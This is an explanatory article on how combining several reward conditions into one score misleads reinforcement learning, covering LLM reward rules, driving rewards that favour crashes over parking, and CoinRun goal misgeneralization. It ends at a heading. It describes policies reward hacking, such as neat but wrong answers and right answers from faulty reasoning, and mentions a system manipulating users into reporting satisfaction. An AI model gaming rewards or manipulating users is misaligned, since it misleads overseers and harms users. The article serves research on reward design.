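# When one reward stands for several conditions: what aggregate scores reveal and hide

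## Background: conditions, reward profiles and aggregate rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a robot that cleans a home. The robot receives a positive reward for placing a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The robot's *policy* is the rule that determines how it behaves. In current systems the policy is usually a trained neural network; for a chatbot, it is the language model that turns a question into an answer.

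The owner of the house wants the robot to put everything in its proper place, break nothing and finish before dinner. Each of these is a *condition*, a requirement that the designer intends the behaviour to meet. Conditions don't come with a numerical measure, so the designer has to choose a measurable *proxy* for what they want, and training optimizes that proxy. Dharna and colleagues suggest visible clutter as a proxy for tidiness. A robot that minimizes visible clutter might push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

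For language models, the proxy takes a few standard forms. A program can compare an answer with a known solution. A *reward model*, trained on human judgements, can predict how good a response is. Or a judge, often another language model, can score the response against a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that are usually weighted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all such evaluators as lossy compression that reduces many features of a response to one number.

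### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose a designer scores a behaviour separately on $K$ conditions. The list of scores, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_K)$, is the behaviour's *reward profile*. The *aggregate reward* is a single number $R = f(r)$, where $f$ is the designer's rule for combining the scores. Sometimes people give an aggregate judgement directly, as when someone marks one answer as better than another without recording how the two compared on each condition.

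Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the field that works with profiles, call $f$ a utility function or scalarisation function. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that $f$ is needed because lists of scores have only a partial order. An answer is better than another if it is at least as good on every condition and better on at least one. But if one answer scores higher on correctness and the other on brevity, the profiles alone do not determine which should rank higher, and the ranking depends on the choice of $f$.

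A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results: $R = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_K r_K$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses a simple weighted sum to train the model R1-Zero to reason through mathematics and coding problems, adding an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. A *conjunction* gives a reward only when the behaviour meets every condition in a group; for yes-or-no scores, it is the product $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_K$. *Gating* rewards one condition only when the behaviour also meets another, more important one. If the first of three conditions gates the other two, $R = r_1(1 + r_2 + r_3)$.

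An answer to a mathematics question may need to be correct, well formatted and short. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, describes accuracy, format and length rewards, which developers combine. If each reward is 1 or 0, an answer has one of eight possible reward profiles.

| Profile (correct, formatted, short) | Equal-weight sum | Conjunction | Gate on correctness |
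|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1,0,1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) highlights the profiles with a single 1. Under equal weights, a correct answer that is messy and long earns the same reward as a wrong answer that is only tidy or only short. A wrong answer that is both tidy and short, with profile (0,1,1), even beats the correct answer at (1,0,0), scoring 2 against 1.

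The conjunction removes that reversal by giving zero reward to all seven profiles that fall short of complete success. The gate ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and still distinguishes a perfect answer from a merely correct one, but it scores all four wrong profiles zero and so can't distinguish between them.

These differences matter because training compares answers with one another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Answers above the mean become more likely and answers below it less likely. If three answers in a group of four have the profile (0,1,1) and one has (1,0,0), the equal-weight sum gives 2, 2, 2 and 1. The only correct answer is then about 1.7 standard deviations below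 the mean, so training makes it less likely. The gate gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which puts the same answer about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The conjunction gives four zeros, in which case the reward provides no learning signal, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*.

A gate can be gradual rather than all-or-nothing. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a search agent (a language model that looks things up before it answers) whose reward began as correctness alone and later became a weighted sum of five scores. A gated formula, $R = F + F\sigma(F)\,A$, then replaced the sum. Here $F$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, $A$ is the total of the bonuses and penalties for search behaviour,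 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier on $A$ is 0 when the answer is entirely wrong, 0.311 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.731 at $F = 1$, so a half-right answer still gets some reward for good search behaviour. Because $A$ includes the penalties for wasteful searching, an entirely wrong answer scores the same after thirty searches as after one. Verma warns that if correct answers are very rare, the multiplier stays at or near 0 almost everywhere and the policy learns nothing about search behaviour.

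It also matters which condition gates the others. *DeepResearcher* (2025) checks format first, giving −1 to a badly formatted answer and an accuracy score to any other. *FEVO* (2025), on a language model for finance, gives 2.0 for a correct answer in the right format, −1.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −2.0 for any answer in the wrong format. The program does not check whether badly formatted answers are correct, so a score of −2.0 can mean either a right or a wrong answer. One practical reason to check format first is that a program often cannot find the final answer unless the model has put it in the expected place.

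### Four ways a score can mislead

*Aliasing* occurs when different reward profiles receive the same aggregate reward. Someone who sees a 2 in the equal-weight column cannot tell whether the answer was too long, badly formatted or wrong. Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a flawed evaluator gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The problem also arises outside training. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), recommends reporting a model's capability, its robustness and its developer's disclosures separately, because a single safety score would merge them.

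Unequal weights can remove some of the ties. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.0 for correctness and 0.1 for format, so its four profiles have distinct totals of 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, with correct answers ranked highest. With three conditions, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give each of the eight profiles its own total from 0 to 7, and (1,0,0) now scores 4, above the 3 for (0,1,1).

*Compensation* means making up for a failed condition by scoring on others. A rule can allow compensation without aliasing, or alias without allowing compensation. The conjunction aliases seven profiles and permits no compensation. The 4-2-1 sum aliases nothing when each score is 0 or 1, but a wrong answer can still earn up to three points for neatness and brevity. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies compensation as the weakness of the standard rubric reward, a normalized weighted sum, because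 a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the loss on easier ones. One alternative it describes is to group criteria and give credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it.

Verma's claim that changing the weights of a sum only moves the exploit somewhere else is too strong for yes-or-no conditions and one answer at a time, as the 4-2-1 example shows. The claim is more plausible for averages, which matter because training raises the *mean* reward over many answers. Under those weights, a policy that is correct on 70% of questions but never neat or short averages 2.8, while a policy that is never correct but always neat and short averages 3. Hard questions that need long working may force a similar choice. Under the gate, the two policies average 0.7 and 0.

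Graded scores can also let a less accurate answer outrank a more accurate one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on search agents, caps the bonus for good retrieval at 0.25 so that an answer with a perfect accuracy score always outranks one with a score of zero. But an answer with accuracy 0.50 and the full bonus totals 0.75, which beats an answer with accuracy 0.70 and no bonus.

A small experiment by Yamashita and colleagues shows how completely an average can hide a failure. They trained a policy to write programs for FizzBuzz, an exercise in which a program replaces multiples of one number with "Fizz", multiples of another with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. With the numbers 3 and 11, the only input that is a multiple of both is 33, so it was the only test of the "FizzBuzz" rule. Partway through training with the share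 of tests passed as the reward, the policy passed 98.07% of the tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. Failing one test in sixty lowers the reward by less than 2%.

Compensation can be appropriate. A designer may accept a slightly longer answer in exchange for a much clearer one, and a weighted sum expresses that trade-off well. Compensation becomes a problem when the designer regards a condition as non-negotiable but the formula lets high scores on other conditions make up for failing it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a linear sum is simple to implement but may not capture the intended behaviour, and that non-linear functions can capture it better but complicate the algorithms.

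The other two ways of misleading do not depend on $f$. *Two conditions can coincide on every training example.* Suppose every correct answer in the training set is short and every wrong one is long. Then the scores for correctness and brevity are equal on every example, and a policy that has learned only to be brief earns the same reward as one that has learned to be correct. No weighting, conjunction or gate can separate the two policies, and neither can a designer who inspects the full profile, because the two columns are identical. The fix is to add an example in which the conditions differ, such as a long correct answer. The reverse problem, inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, has a similar limitation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the recorded data look the same under both, and no method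 that uses only those data can identify the right one.

Finally, *the score can omit a condition*. If nobody checks whether the answer is safe, safety has no entry in the profile, so $f$ cannot take it into account. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in simulated environments on nine deliberately flawed rewards. One reward for managing an epidemic ignored the political cost of restrictions, and one for dosing insulin ignored the cost of treatment. By their tally, both led to policies that did badly on the true objective, compared with one of the four rewards that included the right conditions but gave one the wrong weight. Nine rewards are too few to estimate a general rate, but the result makes sense, because even a small weight gives a condition some influence on the policy that an omitted condition lacks.

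Aliasing and compensation are faults of the combining rule. The profile contained the lost information, and using another rule or keeping the profile itself could have preserved it. Coincidence and omission would remain under any rule. Omission in particular cannot be detected from the reward alone, so evaluators use a *held-out criterion*, which they apply in evaluation but keep out of the training reward.

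### Reward hacking when every component is valid

A designer has a specification problem when the reward as written departs from what the designer wants. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it fails to rank behaviours as the true objective would. Training on such a proxy can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the proxy reward in a way that makes the intended result worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A misranking does no harm if the policy never produces the behaviours in question, but optimization favours behaviours that the proxy scores too highly. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loophole. A policy can satisfy a flawed reward as written without doing what the designer intended, as the robot that hides clutter does, or it can break constraints that the designer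 assumed the environment would enforce.

Yuan and colleagues argue that an aggregate score can lead to reward hacking even when every component is accurate, whereas the usual explanation is a faulty measurement, such as a reward model that mistakes length for quality. In the three-condition example, the correctness, format and length checks can each measure their own condition perfectly, and the sum still places (0,1,1) above (1,0,0). They treat this as a separate phenomenon, "aggregation-induced reward hacking". By the ordering test, the aggregate is an ordinary misspecified proxy whose flaw is in $f$, but the separate name is useful in practice because an engineer who audits the components one by one will find nothing wrong with any of them.

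The misranking becomes a hack because the conditions differ in difficulty. A model can learn to close its tags and keep its answers brief within a few updates, while learning to solve harder problems takes much longer. The equal-weight sum rewards each condition equally, so the model gains the easier points first. Once most sampled answers are neat, short and wrong, each group has few correct answers for the algorithm to reinforce, and those few may score below the mean, as in the group of four above. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in, and in their mathematics training the total reward rose while accuracy fell.

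Shrinking the rewards for easy steps helps less than it seems when a task has many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding an intermediate goal as if it were an end, even slightly, can produce severe misalignment in environments where the policy cannot often reach the highly rewarded states. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a tenth of a point each time it picks up a mug, and a full point once the kitchen is clean, can earn more by picking up the same mug all afternoon. Removing the small reward is not a general solution either. Skalse and colleagues find that leaving terms out of a reward usually does not make it safe to optimize.

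## Driving rewards that trade collisions against progress

A self-driving car should reach its destination, avoid collisions, obey the law and give its passengers a comfortable ride. These conditions conflict, since a car that stays parked meets all of them except the first. Designers usually combine them in a weighted sum. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning and examines ten of the rewards closely. Only one of those ten papers fully specified its training problem, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for details.

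The review proposes eight sanity checks for a reward function. Four identify definite faults: extra rewards that change which policy is best, rankings that people would reject, an unwanted tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit. The other four identify warning signs: a missing condition, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and a paper that leaves out part of the problem description. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested failed the first three checks.

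### Rewards for good habits

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for behaviour that should help a policy succeed, on top of the reward for the outcome. It is tempting in driving because a trip's value depends mostly on how it ends, and an untrained policy rarely reaches the end. Knox and colleagues found clear shaping in 13 of the 19 publications and arguable cases in two more. Some rewards included a bonus for overtaking, while others penalised changing lanes, straying from the centre of the lane or having the turn signal on.

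These habits often go with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. One team that trained cars for a racing game admitted that its cars didn't take the best line through the track because the reward kept them in the middle.

Some ways of shaping a reward are safe, meaning that the extra rewards come with some guarantee against harming what the policy learns. A common guarantee is that adding them doesn't change which policies are best. Of the eight closely examined papers with clear shaping, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. Most also compared their policies on some measure other than the reward, so if a policy crashed often, a reader couldn't tell whether the algorithm had failed to maximize the reward or had maximized a bad one.

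Trade-offs between real outcomes, such as fuel and collisions, are less worrying than shaping rewards, which can lead to reward hacking. With sensible weights, the cost of fuel will almost never affect whether the car collides.

### A crash compared with a parked car

The second check compares the total rewards of two trips that people can easily rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total.

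CIRL, a 2018 method for urban driving, is one of the seven. Its reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h at every time step, ten times a second. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 points a second, so it makes up for the collision penalty in a sixth of a second. Knox and colleagues consider a car that completes half of a 1 km trip at that speed and then crashes. Even after they subtract another 1,000 points for a second in the opposite lane, the car has 16,900 points, while a parked car has none.

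This is compensation, the same weakness that affects weighted checklists for medical answers. The weights determine how much progress offsets a collision, and probably no one chose that amount. It depends on details unrelated to safety, such as the unit of speed and the length of a time step. If the simulator ran at twenty steps a second and the formula stayed the same, driving would add twice as much reward, but a collision would still subtract 100.

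The way researchers set the weights makes such accidents likely. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. This can produce a decent policy in the simulator used for tuning, but it doesn't require anyone to work out how many metres of progress a collision is worth.

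### How much risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards did rank the parked car above the crash. Whether they ranked it far enough above is the subject of the third check, which compares staying parked with a gamble. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip ends in a crash, and let $G$ be the total reward for a trip. The *indifference point* is the value of $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

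$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{crash}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{success})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{idle})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}.$$

(Knox and colleagues use $p$ for the probability of success, which gives the same threshold.) A policy that crashes less often than this threshold scores better than a parked car.

Suppose a designer gives +100 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash. The break-even crash probability is $p = 100/1000 = 0.1$, so the reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. If each trip is 10 km long, that is roughly one collision per 100 km (95 km if the crash comes halfway through the trip). People would not accept that crash rate in a real car, even though the penalty is nine times as large as the bonus. For the reward to favour driving only when the car averages more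 than 2,000 km between collisions, the penalty would need to be about −20,000.

The table shows the same calculation for CIRL and for the two published rewards that passed the second check. One of those two was used to train a car to cross intersections, and the other, LeTS-Drive's, to drive through crowds.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
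|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None: even a certain crash beats parking |
| Intersection crossing | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% per trip |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 3.8% per trip |

The intersection reward gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision, and it accepts a crash on about one crossing in six. LeTS-Drive was the most cautious of the nine. Its penalty is at least 500 and grows with the square of the car's speed, but its trips are only about 40 metres long, so a 3.8% risk per trip means one collision for every 1.02 km. (The review's appendix prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash. The stated formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that matches the published threshold.)

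Knox and colleagues compared these thresholds with human driving. None of the nine rewards required a policy to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States. Under LeTS-Drive, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for those drivers and still earn as much reward as a parked car.

Knox and colleagues call the human figures "very rough bounds" on the risk that American society accepts. The figures start from police-reported collisions per kilometre, which leave out many minor ones, and the figure for drunk teenagers is the rate for all drivers of that age multiplied by 37, the relative risk from a separate study. Turning across an intersection is also more dangerous than driving an average stretch of road, so the comparison is harsh on rewards for short, difficult manoeuvres.

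The thresholds also depend on assumptions. LeTS-Drive gives no bonus for arriving, so parking is worse than driving only because time penalties build up until the episode ends. Knox and colleagues assume this happens after 120 seconds. With a 60-second limit, the threshold would be about 3.2 km per collision, which is three times stricter but still hundreds of times too lenient, so errors of this size don't change the conclusion.

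### The case for lenient penalties

A collision penalty that looks too small may still be reasonable, because it keeps the car moving early in training. A new policy drives badly, so under a large penalty it may earn more reward by staying still. The car would then never gather the experience it needs to improve.

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) chose the reward weights for a motorway policy by trial and error. They warned that too small a weight on speed could leave the car immobile. Their reward subtracts 20 for a collision and half the squared difference between the car's speed and a desired 21 m/s. Standing still for one second therefore loses about 220 points, as much as eleven collisions. In simulated traffic, the resulting policy crashed in 11 of 400 runs.

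Knox and colleagues reply that the argument rests on confusing the task with the method of learning it. How bad a collision is doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives, so the true reward should reflect the risk people would accept on a real road. If that reward is too harsh for an untrained policy, the designer can start from one that already drives fairly well, or use a smaller collision penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

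The reply seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it, and they list an experimental demonstration as future work. Makantasis and colleagues instead relied less on the reward for safety, adding fixed rules that overrode an action if it would leave too little room to the car in front or cut in on a faster one behind. With the rules on, the same 400-run test produced no collisions, and the average speed fell by at most 0.17 m/s.

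### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

The review describes research up to about 2020, and some of its complaints still apply. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many shaping terms in work on CARLA, a popular driving simulator, including bonuses for each collision-free time step and penalties for jerky steering. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large collision penalty, intended to ensure that avoiding collisions "dominates all other driving objectives". A large penalty can't ensure this by itself, because the trade-off also depends on all the other rewards the car can earn.

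*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car earns 0, then on those terms alone driving scores better on average than staying parked, even if up to 71% of trips end in a vehicle collision, or up to 62% in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Rewards for progress before the crash would raise both figures. This calculation covers only the reward, and a training method can add safeguards outside it.

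*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) drops most of the shaping. The policy earns one point for each percent of the route it completes. Speeding and other minor violations multiply the points for that time step by a factor below 1, which is a gradual form of gating. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point.

The fixed total of 100 points was partly a response to a loophole in the reward of Roach, an earlier planner. Roach rewards a car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and collect the reward for waiting at the next red. With a fixed total, a policy can't earn extra reward this way.

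Whether the simpler reward beat the Roach reward depended on batch size. Jaeger and colleagues used a driving score that multiplies route completion by a penalty for each infraction. With small batches of training data, the Roach reward scored 34 and the simpler reward 21. With batches four times as large, the simpler reward scored 38 and the Roach reward 2, because on many routes the Roach policy hardly moved and kept collecting rewards for position and orientation. Shaping can therefore leave a car at a standstill even without a harsh collision penalty. Across these two batch sizes, the simpler reward's best score was only four points higher than the Roach reward's. The much larger improvement, to 64, came with 300 million training samples, which the simpler reward made practical because it worked with large batches.

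CaRL nevertheless fails the second check, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the extra penalty small to avoid discouraging the policy from driving early in training, which is the old argument for leniency. A crash loses points mostly because the car can no longer complete the rest of the route. The total loss is 51 points at the halfway point, but only 6 with 5% of the route left. The best possible policy still finishes every route without a collision, so the flaw matters most when a safe trip is impossible, such as on an icy road where a sensible person would stay at home but this reward favours setting off.

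*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports safe policies without an explicit collision penalty, provided the car receives no reward after a crash. The method relies on a dense shaping reward to steer the car away from danger beforehand.

Other researchers have kept the weighted sum but postponed the choice of weights. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) draws each car's weights at random during training and gives them to the policy as input, a technique called *reward conditioning*. The collision weight varies between 0 and 3, and after training the designers fix it at 3 for a "careful-driver" setting. They can compare several trade-offs between collisions and progress without training a new policy for each. But 3 is only the strictest value in a range that someone still has to choose, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out.

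Conditioning also can't make up for a condition that the reward leaves out. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) confirmed that conditioning produced the variety of driving styles they wanted, but their policies still exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

Evaluation has also changed. A car that barely moves can have a low collision rate, so *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) prefers a measure that counts an episode as a success only if the car reaches its goal without a collision. Progress then can't make up for a collision in the same episode, but successes in some episodes can still make up for collisions in others. On one benchmark, the proposed method had a collision rate of 2.25%, against 1.92% for the baseline, and the paper treats the difference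 as offset by more frequent arrivals.

The most direct way to keep progress from outweighing collisions is to rank the conditions. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses verification software to check that gains elsewhere never offset a safety penalty. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) keeps a single number but adds terms for risk. In moderate traffic, collisions fell from 42.5% to 35.5% as the reward gained more terms.

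*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) cites the Knox review and keeps the scores separate until the car chooses an action. Its network estimates how each action will turn out for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. The algorithm first discards actions that are worse for safety by more than a set tolerance, then compares the remaining ones on risk in the same way, and so on down the list. Without the tolerance, a negligible gain in distance from other cars would outweigh any amount of progress, and the car might never move.

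The tests used intersections without traffic signals, at three levels of traffic. With a weighted sum of the same objectives, cars crashed in 24.8%, 47.2% and 53.8% of runs. With the ranking, the figures were 17.5%, 31.4% and 35.3%, and successful crossings in the heaviest traffic rose from 43.4% to 63.7%. Without the ranking, separate estimates did not help, and collisions rose to between 40% and 62% when the algorithm averaged them.

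A car that crashes in a third of its runs is still far from safe, and the ranking didn't settle every trade-off. Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a version that applied the ranking only when choosing actions, not during training. It crashed slightly less often at all three traffic levels (13.6%, 27.7% and 33.5%), but it left the road more often and failed to finish more of its runs. They chose the other version as their best because of its success rate, so they accepted a few more collisions in exchange for more completed trips. The differences are small for an experiment with three training runs.

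## Conditions that always coincide in training: CoinRun and final-answer grading

Unlike the driving rewards, the reward in CoinRun, a simple video game, specified exactly what the designers wanted, but the trained policies still learned to do something else.

In each CoinRun level, a character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, with the coin as the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so a policy can't succeed by memorizing a few of them.

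In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin always lay against the right-hand wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They then put the coin in random reachable places and tested the policies without further training. The policies still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one it was trained on.

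Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured the failure in a *CoinRun* replication. Their standard policy got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins, only slightly more often than a crude baseline that could only move or jump to the right. The baseline got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the route. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly come from the trained policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained policy kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

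### Why no change of weights could help

Let $r_1$ be 1 if the policy gets the coin and $r_2$ be 1 if it reaches the end of the level. In every training episode the two scores are equal, so call both of them $x$. The three combining rules then give

$$w_1x + w_2x = (w_1+w_2)\,x, \qquad r_1r_2 = x, \qquad r_1(1+r_2) = 2x.$$

Whatever the weights, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same reward in training, so more episodes of the same kind would favour neither. Langosco and colleagues used the ideal weights, 10 for the coin and 0 for the end of the level, but the policy behaved as if the weights were reversed.

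The choice between the two hypotheses depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

The rewards were also consistent with more than two hypotheses. The policy learned to move right, while a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward during training, learned to associate reward with the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the policy kept moving right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

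### A correct reward and the wrong goal

One way to tell goal misgeneralization from a wrongly specified reward is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. Under most of the driving rewards, a car that crashed halfway scored better than a parked one, so the reward was wrongly specified. A CoinRun policy that runs past the coin scores zero under its training reward, which points to goal misgeneralization.

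In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy is capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, the policy may simply lack the skill. In one of their examples, a policy had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the policy followed the bot and kept receiving penalties, even though its inputs included the rewards it had received so far.

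This test works only once the conditions no longer coincide. Suppose the CoinRun designers had mistakenly paid 10 points for reaching the right-hand end instead of for collecting the coin. Every training episode would have earned the same reward, and training could have produced the same policy. The fault would then be a misspecified reward, but the training records would be the same in both cases.

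Levels with the coin somewhere other than the end can distinguish the two conditions. There, a policy that runs past the coin has the profile (0,1) and earns no reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and that moving it more often reduced it further.

It's somewhat surprising that 2% was enough, because a policy that ignores the coin would lose only about 1% of the total reward if it still hit about half of the moved coins by accident. The FizzBuzz policy that Yamashita and colleagues trained neglected a test worth more than that. Langosco and colleagues also trained policies to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, but a little variety was not enough there. When they let the cheese's position vary within an area around the corner, the policies kept relying on location until the area was quite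 large.

Shah and colleagues found a similar result in a game where a policy collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the policy kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned it a reward. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

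Rare exceptions barely affect the average reward, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training for the worst case instead. The policy trains more on levels where its score falls furthest below the best possible score. This made the failure less common but did not eliminate it.

Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm observed 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidate reward functions. A person who saw an image typical of each could pick the right one. With that choice, the policy got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that averaged the two candidates without asking anyone. The algorithm is a proprietary product of the lead author's company, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

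More data can't settle what the designer wants, though. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape, which the training reward did not distinguish.

### One mark for the answer and the reasoning

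A solution to a mathematics problem should have the right answer and sound reasoning. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. Much of the training of reasoning models uses outcome supervision because a program can easily compare a final answer with a known one.

Sound reasoning normally leads to the right answer, so the two conditions mostly coincide. But a model can also reach the right answer by guessing or by making two mistakes that cancel out. Unlike CoinRun levels with moved coins, such solutions do appear during training, but the grader gives them full marks because it never checks the steps. A right answer with unsound reasoning, (1,0), therefore earns the same reward as (1,1), and adding more problems won't distinguish the two unless someone or something checks the reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026)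 points out that whether this counts as a grading error depends on the intended reward. If the designer wants only the right answer, full marks are correct.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. One model learned from final answers alone, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions per model, all of which had the correct final answer.

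| Training | How the solution was selected | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

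The first two models have similar final-answer accuracy, but almost a fifth of the first model's correct answers came with a faulty step, compared with about a ninth of the second's. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but on the way it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". In the last column, the low end of each range counts only faults that both raters marked, and the high end counts any fault that either rater marked. These ranges are wide, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is fairly consistent.

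The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for whether a solution ended in the right answer. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than computing the answer. As in CoinRun, the model learned what was easier to learn, but here that was also more useful. Training a policy on this reward model, instead of directly on final answers, cut the share of correct answers with faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be special to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

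### Training a model to grade proofs

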